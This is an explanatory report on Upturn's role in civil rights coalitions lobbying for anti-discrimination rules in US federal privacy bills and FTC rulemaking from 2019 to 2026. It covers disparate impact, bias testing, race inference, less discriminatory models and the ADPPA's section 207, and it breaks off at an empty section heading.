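# Upturn and civil rights protections in US federal privacy bills

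## Upturn's part in the civil rights coalition on privacy

Upturn is a nonprofit organization in Washington, D.C., that studies how technology affects people's access to jobs, apartments, loans and public benefits. In 2019 it joined civil rights, consumer and technology groups that were asking Congress to include anti-discrimination rules in any general privacy law. The debate continued over two bipartisan proposals that did not become law, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA) of 2022 and the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA) of 2024.

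David Robinson and Harlan Yu founded Upturn in 2011 as a consulting firm, Robinson + Yu, which advised nonprofits and foundations on civil rights, surveillance, consumer privacy and voting. The firm took its new name in 2015, according to *Upturn, Inc*, a profile on InfluenceWatch, a website that tracks advocacy groups. Upturn dates its conversion into a nonprofit to 2017. Yu, a computer scientist, remained executive director until 2026. The MacArthur Foundation, which awarded Upturn $750,000 in 2017, notes in its *Grant Search* that the group does much of its work in partnership with civil rights and social justice organizations.

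Two of those partners ran much of the coalition's correspondence with Congress. One, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026), is itself a coalition of more than 240 national advocacy organizations, and leaders of the NAACP and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sit on its board. The other, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, was founded in 1963, when President John F. Kennedy wanted private lawyers to provide legal services against racial discrimination.

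### The debate in Congress and its vocabulary

In early 2019, members of Congress were holding hearings and introducing privacy bills because the country had no general privacy law. In 2022 the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, counted more than 20 years of failed attempts to pass one. Meanwhile, states had begun to act alone. California passed its Consumer Privacy Act in 2018, and Lee (2022) testified at a House hearing that five states had passed new privacy laws since that year. Civil rights groups saw the 2019 debate as an opportunity, because a law governing how companies use personal data could also forbid them to use it to discriminate.

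Disparate treatment, one of the legal terms central to the argument that followed, means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. The Ford Foundation's *Lessons from the Table* gives an example from September 2018, when the ACLU filed a complaint against Facebook and ten of its advertisers with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that handles job discrimination. Facebook's tools had let employers show job ads only to men.

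Disparate impact is disproportionate harm to a protected group from a practice that looks neutral but lacks sufficient justification. In April 2019, Aaron Rieke and Miranda Bogen of Upturn, with four coauthors, reported a possible example. Their experiments, summarized in Upturn's list of publications, showed that Facebook's delivery system could skew job and housing ads along race and gender lines even when the advertiser had chosen a broad audience. Whether the skew is unlawful depends on the justification for it, but a rule against disparate treatment alone would probably miss it because the advertiser excludes nobody. The Leadership Conference likewise argues that victims of AI discrimination can almost never prove that a system discriminated on purpose.

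Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. American Action Forum's *Could Congress Finally Move on Privacy* explains that ADPPA would have overridden much state privacy law but spared some, such as the Illinois laws on biometric and genetic information. A private right of action lets individuals sue a company for breaking the law, without waiting for a government agency. California gives people this right for data breaches. Privacy advocates and businesses were still fighting over such a right in 2024, according to American Action Forum's *Where Congress Stands on the American Privacy Rights Act*.

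### The Table and the principles of 2014

Much of the coalition had been meeting for years before it wrote to Congress about privacy. In 2011 the Ford Foundation set up a forum called the Table to bring civil rights organizations together with groups that knew technology. Companies and governments were using automated processes to make decisions about jobs, credit and housing, and few advocacy groups had the expertise to respond. The Table began with four civil rights organizations and six from media justice and public interest technology, and later grew to more than 30. The Leadership Conference's research and education arm hosted monthly meetings in Washington.

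The first joint projects were modest. The Ford Foundation commissioned polling on surprise phone charges and the price of calls from prison, and members had a large say in it. Members also sat in on focus groups in Atlanta, Chicago and New York, and went on a retreat in rural Maine. As the agenda widened, they could propose a topic and volunteer to lead a working group on it. By 2018 and 2019 there were 13 groups. The one on commercial data practices dealt with discrimination and privacy where civil rights law meets consumer protection, which is almost exactly the subject of the letters to Congress that began in 2019. The foundation does not list the group's members or credit it with any letter, so Upturn's role in it, if any, is unknown.

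Ford kept the Table from becoming a formal coalition so that members could disagree. An organization could attend every month and still decline to sign a particular letter. Ford considered the forum good at producing principles and sign-on letters but thought it unrealistic to expect the whole membership to run a campaign for policy reform.

The Table's best-known product was *Civil Rights Principles for the Era of Big Data*, a one-page statement with 14 signatories. The coalition released it on February 27, 2014, during a 90-day White House review of big data. *Civil and Human Rights Orgs Speak Out for the First Time* (2014), from The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, describes this as the first time national civil rights organizations had spoken publicly about big data's importance for disadvantaged groups. The signatories wanted an end to high-tech profiling, fairness in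 automated decisions, respect for constitutional limits such as search warrants, more individual control over personal information, and protection from inaccurate data.

The second of these principles remained in the privacy debate the longest. In it, the signatories argued that computerized decisions in employment, health, education and lending should be judged by their effect on real people, and warned that a system blind to existing disparities can easily reinforce them. That is the reasoning behind disparate impact, though the statement does not use the term. The Obama administration later cited the principles in its report on big data.

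Upturn's predecessor, Robinson + Yu, did not sign the coalition's principles. "We served as technical advisors to that coalition," Rieke, Robinson and Yu wrote in *Civil Rights, Big Data, and Our Algorithmic Future*, a September 2014 report that illustrated the principles with concrete cases. One concerned E-Verify, the government's system for checking whether new employees may work in the country, whose error rate was 20 times higher for foreign-born workers than for native-born workers. Wade Henderson, then head of the Leadership Conference, wrote the foreword. Robinson repeated the phrase "technical advisors" in The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *New Report Highlights Where Big Data and Civil Rights Intersect* (2014), and neither he nor his colleagues claimed to have drafted the principles.

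Ford's history of the Table comes closer. Consultants, whom the foundation does not name at that point, helped members draft position statements on civil rights principles and produced reports on topics including body-worn cameras, online lead generation, payday loans and predictive policing. Upturn published reports on all four of those subjects between 2015 and 2017, so Robinson + Yu was very likely one of the consultants. But Ford's membership list marks three other firms as consultants and shows Upturn only as an ordinary member that joined after 2011. Upturn also says that it coordinated the development of civil rights principles on police body cameras in 2015, but it makes no such claim about the 2014 principles. So Robinson + Yu certainly advised those who wrote the 2014 principles and probably helped with the wording, but there is no direct proof that it helped draft them.

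### What Upturn signed, and what it did not

On February 13, 2019, more than 40 organizations, including Upturn, sent Congress a letter calling for civil rights protections in privacy legislation, according to The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Over 40 Civil Rights, Civil Liberties, and Consumer Groups Call on Congress* (2019). They asked that any new law be consistent with the five principles from 2014, and the National Consumer Law Center's copy of the letter (NCLC, 2019) repeats the 2014 wording on profiling exactly.

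Two months later, 26 groups sent Congress a longer, more specific set of demands, which the Lawyers' Committee publicized. Upturn did not sign, and neither did the ACLU, the NAACP, the Center for Democracy & Technology or the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), all of which had signed in February. Upturn remained interested in the subject. Four days before the April letter, Rieke and Corrine Yu argued in *The Atlantic* that digital platforms were making civil rights laws harder to enforce.

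Upturn also signed a revised version of the principles in October 2020, with 25 others. Open MIC's *Civil Rights Leaders Announce Principles to Protect Civil Rights and Technology* (2020) gives the full text, which is blunter than the original. The signatories had asked in 2014 for automated decisions to be fair, and they now added that in many high-stakes cases the best outcome is to use no automated tool at all.

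Other organizations took the lead when Congress was considering specific bills. A May 2022 letter calling for a comprehensive law lists staff at the Lawyers' Committee and the Leadership Conference as contacts (EPIC, 2022). That December, 23 groups wrote to Speaker Nancy Pelosi asking her to bring ADPPA to a vote of the full House (Consumer Federation of America, 2022). The Leadership Conference, the Lawyers' Committee and the ACLU led the June 2024 protest against changes to APRA, according to EPIC (2024), and the news site The Record counted 55 national organizations behind it. Upturn signed none of these letters, nor one that the Leadership Conference and its allies sent to a House Democratic commission on AI in July 2026.

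Upturn took a leading role in advocacy to federal agencies. Upturn (2022) filed its own 40-page comment with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, which was considering rules on commercial surveillance. A joint letter to the FTC in June 2023 lists Upturn as one of 41 signatories, but the contacts for questions are Logan Koepke of Upturn, David Brody of the Lawyers' Committee and Frank Torres of the Leadership Conference (Upturn, 2023). On Upturn's own site, *Letter to the FTC on Commercial Surveillance and Data Security Rulemaking* has a byline shared with those two organizations. *Civil rights, technology groups make recommendations for FTC commercial surveillance rulemaking*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, gives Upturn more prominence, describing forty groups as joining it. "Co-led" best fits all three accounts of Upturn's role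 in the letter.

| Date | Document | Upturn's part |
|---|---|---|
| February 27, 2014 | Civil rights principles on big data | Predecessor advised the coalition; not a signatory |
| February 13, 2019 | Letter to Congress on data-driven discrimination | Signed |
| April 19, 2019 | Letter to Congress with detailed demands | Not a signatory |
| October 21, 2020 | Revised civil rights principles | Signed |
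| May 25, 2022 | Letter to Congress for a comprehensive privacy law | Not a signatory |
| August 25, 2022 | Coalition letter on ADPPA | Not a signatory |
| November 21, 2022 | Comment to the FTC | Sole author |
| December 9, 2022 | Letter for a House vote on ADPPA | Not a signatory |
| March 6, 2023 | Comment to the Commerce Department on privacy and civil rights | Sole author |
| June 7, 2023 | Joint letter to the FTC | Co-led |
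| June 25, 2024 | Letter against the revised APRA | Not a signatory |
| July 16, 2026 | Letter to House Democrats' AI commission | Not a signatory |

A missing signature does not show opposition. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law endorsed ADPPA in July 2022, just before its markup, the committee session at which members amend a bill and vote on whether to advance it. Five months later, neither the Lawyers' Committee nor the Leadership Conference signed the letter asking for a floor vote on the bill. Similarly, *Senator Markey's AI Civil Rights Act Endorser Quotes*, from the senator's office, contains nothing from Upturn, the Leadership Conference or the Lawyers' Committee about the AI Civil Rights Act of 2025, a Senate bill on algorithmic discrimination, but a collection of quotations may leave out some endorsers.

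Organizations can stay off a letter for practical reasons. Ford found that joint work took a lot of staff time, which was hard on small organizations, and that members' different decision-making procedures made coordination difficult. Upturn also had other work in the second half of 2022, while ADPPA was waiting for a vote. It wrote the FTC comment, testified on a District of Columbia bill against algorithmic discrimination, and helped bring a federal discrimination charge against Meta over job ads. It had dealt directly with Congress earlier, but on narrower questions. Rieke testified to a House task force in July 2019 about new kinds of data in credit scoring, and in February 2020 Upturn and the Leadership Conference wrote to a House subcommittee about hiring technology.

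Upturn's list of its work, as of June 2026, has no item on ADPPA or APRA. This is weak evidence that Upturn said nothing about them, since the list also omits the 2019 letter and the 2020 principles, which Upturn signed. Upturn came closest to taking a position on the bills in *National Telecommunications and Information Administration Comments on Privacy, Equity, and Civil Rights*, the March 2023 filing with the Commerce Department. In it, Koepke and Yu asked the agency to help ensure that privacy legislation would not interfere with the use of sensitive demographic data to test for discrimination. A company cannot compare its algorithm's results for Black and white applicants without knowing or estimating each applicant's race. The request would apply to a bill like ADPPA, but Koepke and Yu did not name, back or oppose any bill.

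Some advocacy on a bill produces no signatures. On May 30, 2024, less than four weeks before the protest over APRA, the Leadership Conference's technology center gathered civil rights, technology, consumer and labor leaders to discuss federal privacy legislation (The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, *Snapshot*, 2024). Private lobbying, such as a call to committee staff or a marked-up draft, leaves even less of a public trace. Upturn may have done some of this work on ADPPA or APRA, but neither the signature lists nor its own publications can show whether it did.

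## The case for anti-discrimination rules in privacy law

For more than 50 years, federal law has forbidden shops, landlords and employers to discriminate, and the coalition that wrote to Congress in February 2019 wanted the same protection on the internet. It complained of false voting information aimed at African Americans, job ads that excluded people by profile, and predatory payday and student loans. Personal data made all of these easier, so the coalition told Congress that "privacy rights are civil rights" and asked it to reject any privacy bill that did not address the connection.

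Their letter had little legal detail. Companies would have to anticipate and protect against disparate impacts, but the signatories did not explain how, or who would have to prove what in court. They did insist that individuals be able to enforce the law, because marginalized communities had been unable to rely on the government to protect their rights.

### From principles to bill text

A month later, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law gave the details in *The Online Civil Rights and Privacy Act of 2019* (2019), a model bill it released with Free Press Action, a media policy group. The committee's director, Kristen Clarke, said in Free Press's announcement that civil rights laws "were never intended to omit the digital public square."

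The bill would have made it illegal to process personal information in a way that discriminates in housing, employment, credit, insurance or education. It covered disparate impact as well as disparate treatment. A person suing over disparate impact would first have to show that a company's processing caused such an impact on a protected group. The company would then have to show that the processing was necessary for a substantial, legitimate interest. If the company did so, the person could still win by showing that another practice would serve the same interest with less discriminatory effect.

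Normally the person would also have to identify which component of the process caused the harm. This is hard with machine learning, because a model may combine hundreds of variables, none of which produces the disparity alone. The bill therefore presumed that such models cannot be separated into parts for analysis, and let people challenge a model as a whole unless the company proved otherwise.

Other provisions extended the rules for public accommodations, such as hotels and restaurants, to any business that offers goods or services to the public online. Businesses, except small ones, would have had to audit their data practices for discrimination every year. The bill's limits on discriminatory processing did not apply to internal testing meant to prevent discrimination, an exemption that addressed a problem Upturn raised four years later. According to a summary by the Lawyers' Committee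 for Civil Rights Under Law (2019), the bill's enforcers would have included the FTC, the states and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division.

In their April 2019 letter, the groups turned much of this into ten demands. A signatory lists them in Open MIC's *Civil Rights, Civil Liberties, and Consumer Groups Urge Congress to Protect Marginalized*. The groups called personal data "the raw materials that fuel discrimination" and compared its effects to pollution, a harm that companies impose on others. They also wanted independent researchers to be able to test platforms for discrimination.

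The principles of October 2020 were broader than the April letter and covered government technology as well as business. Open MIC's copy shows that the signatories wanted limits on reusing data for new purposes and a fair appeals process for any technology with serious consequences for people's lives. The principles did not specify burdens of proof or audit schedules.

The coalition returned to legislation in May 2022. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Support a Comprehensive Consumer Privacy Law that Safeguards Civil Rights Online* (2022) lists eight demands.

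| Subject | February 2019 | April 2019 | May 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Stop the use of consumer data to discriminate or deny opportunities | Ban disparate treatment and disparate impact in five areas of life; ban discrimination by online businesses | Ban the use of personal data to discriminate on the basis of protected characteristics |
| Testing | Anticipate and protect against disparate impacts | Audit for bias and privacy risks; let researchers test platforms | Test automated systems for bias and other risks |
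| Enforcement | Agency rules; legal redress for individuals | A well-resourced agency; private right of action | FTC, state attorneys general and private right of action |
| State law | No specific demand | Allow stricter state laws; never preempt state civil rights laws | Preserve state civil rights laws and other important types of state law |
| Personal data | Individual control; protection from inaccurate data | Rights to access, correct and delete data | The same rights, plus data minimization and regulation of data brokers |

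The 2022 list was stronger on data collection but weaker elsewhere. It did not mention disparate impact by name, although testing for bias would normally reveal it. The groups also asked Congress to preserve only certain types of state law, whereas in 2019 they had wanted states to remain free to pass any stricter law. In their letter, they told congressional leaders that there were "many avenues" to a good law. They may have been leaving room to compromise because a bipartisan bill looked possible.

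### Three gaps in civil rights law

Employers, landlords and lenders were already subject to civil rights laws, so the coalition had to explain why Congress or an agency should add more. Upturn gave its fullest answer in November 2022, while ADPPA, which included civil rights protections in section 207, was waiting for a House vote. The FTC (2022) had asked the public whether it should write new rules on how companies collect, analyze and sell consumer data. Upturn (2022) replied by naming three gaps in existing law, all of which would be equally good reasons for Congress to act.

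One gap in existing civil rights law is that it may not cover companies that sell hiring tests. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against job discrimination, applies to employers, unions and employment agencies. Many employers now buy personality or aptitude tests from outside vendors. If such a test screens out Black applicants without good reason, a rejected applicant can sue the employer, but in Upturn's reading usually not the vendor. This limit is uncertain because the definition of an employment agency is broad and few courts have interpreted it. Winning a suit against one employer would change only that employer's practice, even if dozens of others used the same test. Applicants also may not know what to challenge. When Upturn's staff applied for hourly jobs at 15 large employers around Washington, they could not tell whether the companies ranked people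 by their test scores or rejected everyone below a cutoff.

Other harms occur outside the areas that the main civil rights laws regulate. Upturn's example is speech recognition, the software behind voice assistants and automatic captions. Researchers tested five systems and found error rates twice as high for Black speakers as for white speakers. Traditional civil rights law offers little protection to a customer who pays the same price for a worse product, because that customer has not lost a job, a loan or an apartment. The 2019 model bill would probably have covered this harm through its rule on online businesses.

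Finally, the laws seldom require companies to look for discrimination before someone complains. An audit found that one résumé-screening algorithm gave heavy weight to the name Jared and to having played high school lacrosse. That audit took place before the tool went into use, but few companies are legally required to run one. High overall accuracy can also hide discrimination. Upturn gives the example of a system that is right 90% of the time, which could be right for everyone in a majority making up 90% of the population and wrong for everyone else.

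Upturn proposed to fill these gaps with the FTC's unfairness authority. This authority lets the agency act against a practice that causes substantial injury if consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury and the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. It covers most industries, though not banks or airlines, and the FTC had already used it against companies that neglected data security. Upturn wanted the agency to treat a failure to test for discrimination the same way.

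The FTC had recently applied the unfairness test to discrimination in a case against Passport Automotive Group, a chain of car dealerships. Passport added a standard markup of two percentage points to customers' financing, and employees could reduce the markup at their discretion. According to the FTC, Black customers paid about $291 more on average than white customers, and Latino customers about $235 more. The extra cost was a substantial injury, and customers could not avoid it because they did not know what others paid. In the FTC's view, a less discriminatory practice could have met any business need.

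Commissioner Noah Phillips dissented, objecting that this reasoning could let the FTC condemn a legitimate practice that had no less harmful alternative, simply because it thought the benefits too small. Upturn replied that a less harmful alternative will nearly always exist for algorithms. That reply depends heavily on how easily companies can find one.

### Why limiting data is not enough

Data minimization, a rule that companies may collect and use only the personal data needed for a permitted purpose, prevents some discrimination by keeping data from companies. But Upturn and its allies warned the FTC in June 2023 that even strong versions often exempt or fail to cover public records, criminal and eviction records, employee records and de-identified data. Companies' use of such data to build algorithms frequently leads to discriminatory results.

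In a hypothetical example, a landlord files to evict a tenant over late rent, then drops the case when she pays. Six years later, she applies for another apartment. A tenant screening company has copied the filing from a court database into its report on her, and the new landlord rejects anyone with an eviction record, as some landlords do.

A minimization rule that exempts public records would not cover the filing. Even without the exemption, the screening company could argue that it needs eviction histories to provide the service its customer ordered. A right to correct inaccurate data would not help her much if the report accurately describes the filing.

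An anti-discrimination rule would give a renter a better argument against a landlord who rejects everyone with an eviction filing. According to Upturn, landlords file evictions against Black renters at twice the rate of white renters, so such a policy probably excludes Black applicants disproportionately. The landlord would have to justify the policy, and the renter could propose a narrower one, such as counting only cases that ended in a judgment against the tenant.

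A rejected tenant who sues for discrimination might still lose for lack of data. In a 2020 case over criminal background checks, a federal appeals court would not accept national figures in place of statistics on the employer's own applicant pool. Few rejected tenants could get the equivalent figures from a landlord. To reduce the burden of proof, Upturn asked the FTC to presume that using records known to be discriminatory in their origins and effects is unfair.

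A new rule may also add least in housing. The Fair Housing Act already applies to landlords, and the Justice Department argued in January 2023 that it applies to tenant screening companies too. The companies often insist that they only supply information and make no housing decisions. A new rule could settle that dispute and require the companies to test their scores before selling them.

### Testing for bias requires demographic data

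The simplest way to get the data for a bias test is to ask people their race, but federal rules generally forbid lenders from doing so on loans other than mortgages. The Federal Reserve considered lifting this ban in 1996 and 2003 but kept it both times. The Fed does let lenders collect the information to test themselves, but hardly any do, according to Koepke and Yu.

The usual substitute for data on race is to infer it from surname and address, using a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. The method starts with the racial makeup of people who share a surname, then adjusts for where the person lives. Suppose, with invented figures and only two groups, that 60% of people with a certain surname are Black and 40% are white, so the odds that an applicant with that name is Black are 3 to 2. If a Black person is also four times as likely as a white person to live in the applicant's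 neighborhood, the odds rise to 6 to 1, a probability of about 86%. The calculation assumes that surname and neighborhood are unrelated within each group.

A guess with an 86% probability is too unreliable for labeling one person. But an analyst can weight each decision by these probabilities across thousands of applicants and estimate the approval rate for each group. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that oversees consumer lending, has used this method to check lenders for discrimination. It works better for older people than for younger ones, and it can overstate or understate a disparity.

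The best measure also depends on the kind of discrimination. Airbnb wanted to know whether hosts and guests treated each other differently because of race, so it had an outside partner's staff record the race they perceived from first names and photographs. Perceived race suits that purpose because hosts react to what they see. It would be less useful for checking whether software works equally well for people of different backgrounds.

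A strict privacy law could block all of these approaches. If a company could collect race only when it needed the information to provide a requested service, a lender could not ask car loan applicants for it, because race isn't needed to make the loan. A ban on inferring sensitive traits, or on reusing addresses for a new purpose, would also prevent the lender from estimating race. Without this data, the lender could truthfully say it knew of no disparity in its decisions, even if one existed.

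Koepke and Yu asked that privacy legislation leave room for testing, but they also proposed that companies be required to store demographic data separately and use it only to detect discrimination. Those safeguards would reduce the privacy risk without removing it, because a list of customers' races could still leak, or the company could use it for something else.

### Searching for less discriminatory models

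Testing can reveal a disparity, but a company still has to decide what to do about it. Koepke and Yu argued that making a model fairer does not have to make it less accurate, contrary to a common assumption. They cited research on what computer scientists call model multiplicity, which means that developers can often build several models that are equally accurate overall but make different predictions about individuals. Some of those models produce smaller disparities than others, even when they learn from the same data.

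The invented figures below show how this can happen. A lender tests two models on 1,000 past borrowers, 500 white and 500 Black. In each group, 400 people repaid their loans.

| Result | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| White borrowers approved | 400 (80%) | 390 (78%) |
| Black borrowers approved | 300 (60%) | 360 (72%) |
| People who repaid but whom the model rejects | 130 | 105 |
| People who defaulted but whom the model approves | 30 | 55 |
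| Overall accuracy | 84% | 84% |

Both models make 160 mistakes, but the gap in approval rates is 20 percentage points under Model A and only 6 under Model B. A lender that looked only at accuracy would have no reason to prefer either one, and might choose Model A without knowing about Model B. In a lawsuit, the rejected borrower would have to find Model B, usually without the lender's data or software. Koepke and Yu therefore wanted companies in areas such as credit, jobs and housing to be required to search for less discriminatory alternatives themselves.

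Equal accuracy may not settle the matter, however. In the example, Model B approves 25 more people who repay and 25 more who default. If each good loan earns $1,000 and each default costs $5,000 (also invented figures), switching to Model B costs the lender $100,000. The lender could reasonably argue that the two models do not serve its business equally well.

The law does not settle that argument. In 1989 the Supreme Court held in *Wards Cove v. Atonio*, an employment case, that an alternative must be equally effective, taking its cost into account. Congress overrode that decision for employment two years later but replaced it with a vague standard. Under the Fair Housing Act's regulations, an alternative need only serve the defendant's legitimate interests. The independent monitor of Upstart, an online lender that agreed to outside review of its model, complained that neither agencies nor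 courts had set a concrete threshold. Upturn suggested that a company should adopt a less discriminatory model if any loss of performance is reasonable. This standard would sometimes require the lender to accept Model B despite the cost, but regulators and judges would have to decide what "reasonable" means.

The technical evidence that Upturn cites shows that good alternatives often exist, which supports a duty to search for them, but it does not show that every company will find one. Removing a single person from the training data can also change a model's predictions, so a smaller gap in one test may be partly due to chance. A careful lender would check the result on new applicants before relying on it. If the lender has to infer race, errors in the inference add uncertainty.

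Comparing models can also raise a legal problem, because developers may need to take race into account and a critic could call that disparate treatment. Upturn answered that efforts to remove a disparity do not always treat individuals differently by race. It added that when several models are equally good, no applicant can claim that one model was the correct one and that they were entitled to its result.

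### The rules requested from the FTC, and their fate

In their June 2023 letter, Upturn and its cosigners asked the FTC to declare discrimination an unfair practice. They also asked for a separate rule requiring companies to take reasonable measures to detect and address algorithmic discrimination in sensitive areas. Such measures could include checking a model's performance for different groups, examining its training data for bias, and comparing several models to find a less discriminatory one.

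The signatories wanted the FTC to handle these rules separately from its rules on privacy and data security. They argued that discrimination rules need their own definitions and that a single rule on everything would be needlessly complex. Separate proceedings would also be easier for the agency's staff to manage and for outside groups to follow, but each would need its own time and political support.

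The FTC never proposed either rule. In December 2024, more than two years after its original request for comments, it had still not published a proposal on any part of the subject, according to The Record's *Trump FTC pick seen as mixed bag for data privacy enforcement*. President-elect Donald Trump had just chosen Andrew Ferguson to lead the agency. Ferguson believed that Congress should write privacy law and had called for an end to "the FTC's attempt to become an AI regulator."

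In January 2026 the FTC's consumer protection director said there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" among the agency's planned rules, according to National Law Review's *FTC Signals Pause on AI Regulation* (2026). The FTC's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities* (2026) puts enforcement ahead of new rules and mentions the commercial surveillance rule only in a footnote. It also announced that the agency was rescinding its policy on biometric information, partly because fear of disparate impact accusations might deter companies from innovating. The FTC does not appear to have formally withdrawn the commercial surveillance rulemaking, but Angel's *From Privacy to the Data Economy* (2026) judges it defunct and unlikely to produce a final rule.

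## What the bills of 2019 to 2022 offered, and the dispute over their compromises

Seven months after the April 2019 letter, Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced a bill that met many of the coalition's demands. Its three cosponsors were all Democrats. The Consumer Online Privacy Rights Act (COPRA) prohibited uses of personal data that unlawfully discriminated in housing, employment, credit or education, and required yearly assessments of algorithms used in those areas. It also let individuals sue and let states keep or pass stricter laws. Free Press Action and EPIC praised the bill (Common Dreams, 2019). EPIC gave it an A-minus and would have given it an A if it had created a separate data protection agency.

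That December, Democratic and Republican staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee released a joint draft, with brackets around the parts they had not agreed on. The whole section on discriminatory uses of data was in brackets, according to the law firm Hunton. Democrats wanted a private right of action and Republicans objected, according to MLex's *Privacy bill discussion draft by House Energy and Commerce Committee* (2019). Staff offered no language on preemption, according to Mintz's *Congressional Privacy Action* (2020).

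The Consumer Federation of America (2020) and five other groups told the committee's leaders that the draft was too weak even to be a starting point. They wanted stronger civil rights protections against biased algorithms. They also complained that the draft still relied on notice and choice, the system in which companies publish privacy policies and treat continued use as agreement. They said they could not judge whether the rest of the law would work without knowing who could enforce it.

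COPRA allowed private lawsuits and left stricter state laws in place, while a 2021 draft from the House committee's Republicans barred private lawsuits and overrode those state laws. ADPPA broke the deadlock in 2022 by allowing private lawsuits but displacing most state privacy laws. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2022) called the civil rights protections in the June discussion draft "strong" and asked the committee to make sure they had no loopholes.

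### The ban on discrimination

The final wording appears in the report that the House Energy and Commerce Committee filed in December 2022. Section 207 began by barring companies from collecting, processing or transferring personal data in a way that discriminates or "otherwise makes unavailable the equal enjoyment of goods or services" because of a person's race, color, national origin, religion, disability or sex. It also applied to nonprofits, telephone companies and contractors that handle data for others.

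Sexual orientation and gender identity are not on the list. Two days before the markup, the ACLU (2022) asked the committee to name them, although it thought that "sex" already covered them because of *Bostock v. Clayton County*, a 2020 Supreme Court decision on job discrimination. The committee did not add them, though it cited *Bostock* in explaining why the bill was needed.

It was less certain whether the ban covered disparate impact. The ACLU argued that courts have generally read the phrase "otherwise makes unavailable" to cover it. In 2015 the Supreme Court relied partly on similar language when it allowed disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. But the justices have been divided on such claims, so the ACLU suggested adding "has a disparate impact" to the ban.

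The committee left the ban unchanged but used the term "disparate impact" twice in the same section's rules on algorithms. A company could have argued that the committee deliberately left the term out of the ban. The committee explained only that the ban followed current Supreme Court precedent, and it did not cite the 2015 housing decision. A disparate impact claim would therefore have been plausible, but a court could have rejected it. The bill also lacked the burdens of proof in the coalition's 2019 model bill, so even a court that accepted such claims would have had to decide how a company could justify a disparity and whether a less discriminatory alternative would defeat that justification.

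The ban did not apply to private clubs, to efforts to diversify a pool of applicants or customers, or to a company's testing of itself to prevent or reduce unlawful discrimination. The self-testing exception solved only part of the problem that Upturn raised in March 2023. A lender could have compared its decisions by race without violating the ban, but the exception did not allow it to collect data on race. The reported bill classed such data as sensitive, and companies could collect sensitive data only when strictly necessary for a product the customer had requested or for certain other purposes, including compliance with a legal obligation. A company that had to assess its algorithms would therefore have had a good argument for collecting the data, while a company that tested voluntarily would have had a weaker one.

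The bill's definitions left larger gaps. Its protections did not cover information that employers collect from job applicants, so the ACLU warned that people who encountered discriminatory hiring software on an employer's website would have no civil rights protection under the bill. It was also unclear whether the vendors of such software would have to assess it. In Upturn's view, Title VII usually fails to reach these vendors. Banks were also exempt, because the FTC does not regulate them, so a bank could have used the same lending software as an online lender without being subject to section 207.

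The bill also excluded public records. In Upturn's example of the renter with an old eviction filing, the screening company could have argued that the law did not cover a filing copied from a court database. But the phrase "goods or services" would probably have covered Upturn's other example, speech recognition software that works worse for Black customers.

### Who had to assess algorithms

Section 207 required large data holders to complete impact assessments, which are documented reviews of the harms an algorithm may cause. The bill defined large data holders as companies with at least $250 million in annual revenue that handled data on more than five million people or devices, and sensitive data on more than 200,000. A large data holder that used an algorithm posing a consequential risk of harm had to complete an assessment within two years of enactment and every year after that.

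The company would have described the algorithm's design, purpose, data and outputs, and assessed whether it was necessary and proportionate. It would also have listed its steps to reduce potential harms, including harms in access to housing, jobs, credit, education, health care and insurance, and disparate impact by race, the other protected characteristics or political party registration. But the bill did not explicitly require the company to report its results for each group or to look for a less discriminatory model. The FTC would have had to publish guidance, in which it might have asked for more.

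Companies below those thresholds had a lighter duty. Any company that knowingly developed an algorithm for consequential decisions had to evaluate its design, inputs and training data before putting it into use. The ACLU considered this evaluation worse than the annual assessments, which would also cover harm after deployment. A model can pass a review on old data and still produce disparities once a different group of customers applies.

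The June draft called for independent audits, which the Leadership Conference praised. In July the ACLU still described the bill as requiring companies to use an outside auditor when possible. The committee's final text contained no such requirement, so companies could have reviewed their own algorithms.

Companies had to send each assessment or evaluation to the FTC within 30 days and give it to Congress on request. Publishing a summary was optional, although the ACLU had asked the committee to make it mandatory. If the FTC learned something solely from these filings, it could use that information only to enforce ADPPA or existing consent orders, not to build a separate case under its unfairness authority. The FTC had to pass any information it obtained about possible discrimination to other federal agencies with power to act, such as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission.

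### Who could sue

Individuals could have sued over discrimination, but not over a missing or careless assessment. A borrower who suspected bias would have had to sue without any right to see the company's assessment, the document most likely to reveal that bias. The ACLU pointed out that people would not know whether a company had done an assessment.

People would also have had to wait to sue until two years after the law took effect, or about two and a half years after enactment. The version before the markup had a four-year delay, to which the ACLU had objected. The bill set no minimum damages, so people would have had to prove their actual losses, which is difficult in privacy cases. Judges could refuse to award lawyers' fees. Companies could still force most adults into private arbitration, and no one could sue a business with less than $25 million in revenue if it handled little data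 and did not get most of its revenue from selling it.

The table compares the reported bill with the eight demands that the coalition had made in May 2022.

| Demand of May 2022 | ADPPA as reported | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban discriminatory uses of personal data | Six protected characteristics; excludes banks, public records and most data on job applicants | Partly met |
| Test automated systems for bias | Yearly for large data holders; before use for other developers; no outside auditor | Partly met |
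| Enforcement by the FTC, states and individuals | All three, with delays and limits on private lawsuits | Met |
| Preserve state civil rights laws and other important state laws | Civil rights laws and many other categories preserved | Met |
| Data minimization | Collection limited to requested services and 17 permitted purposes | Met |
| Rights to access, correct and delete data | Included | Met |
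| Regulate data brokers | Public registry and a single "do not collect" request | Met |
| Transparency that supports oversight and research | Privacy policies in up to ten languages; public summaries of assessments optional | Partly met |

The bill met every demand at least to some extent, partly because the coalition had already dropped some of its most difficult demands from April 2019. Section 207 did not give independent researchers a right to test platforms, and the bill's preemption clause ruled out most stricter state privacy laws.

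### Federal protections in exchange for state laws

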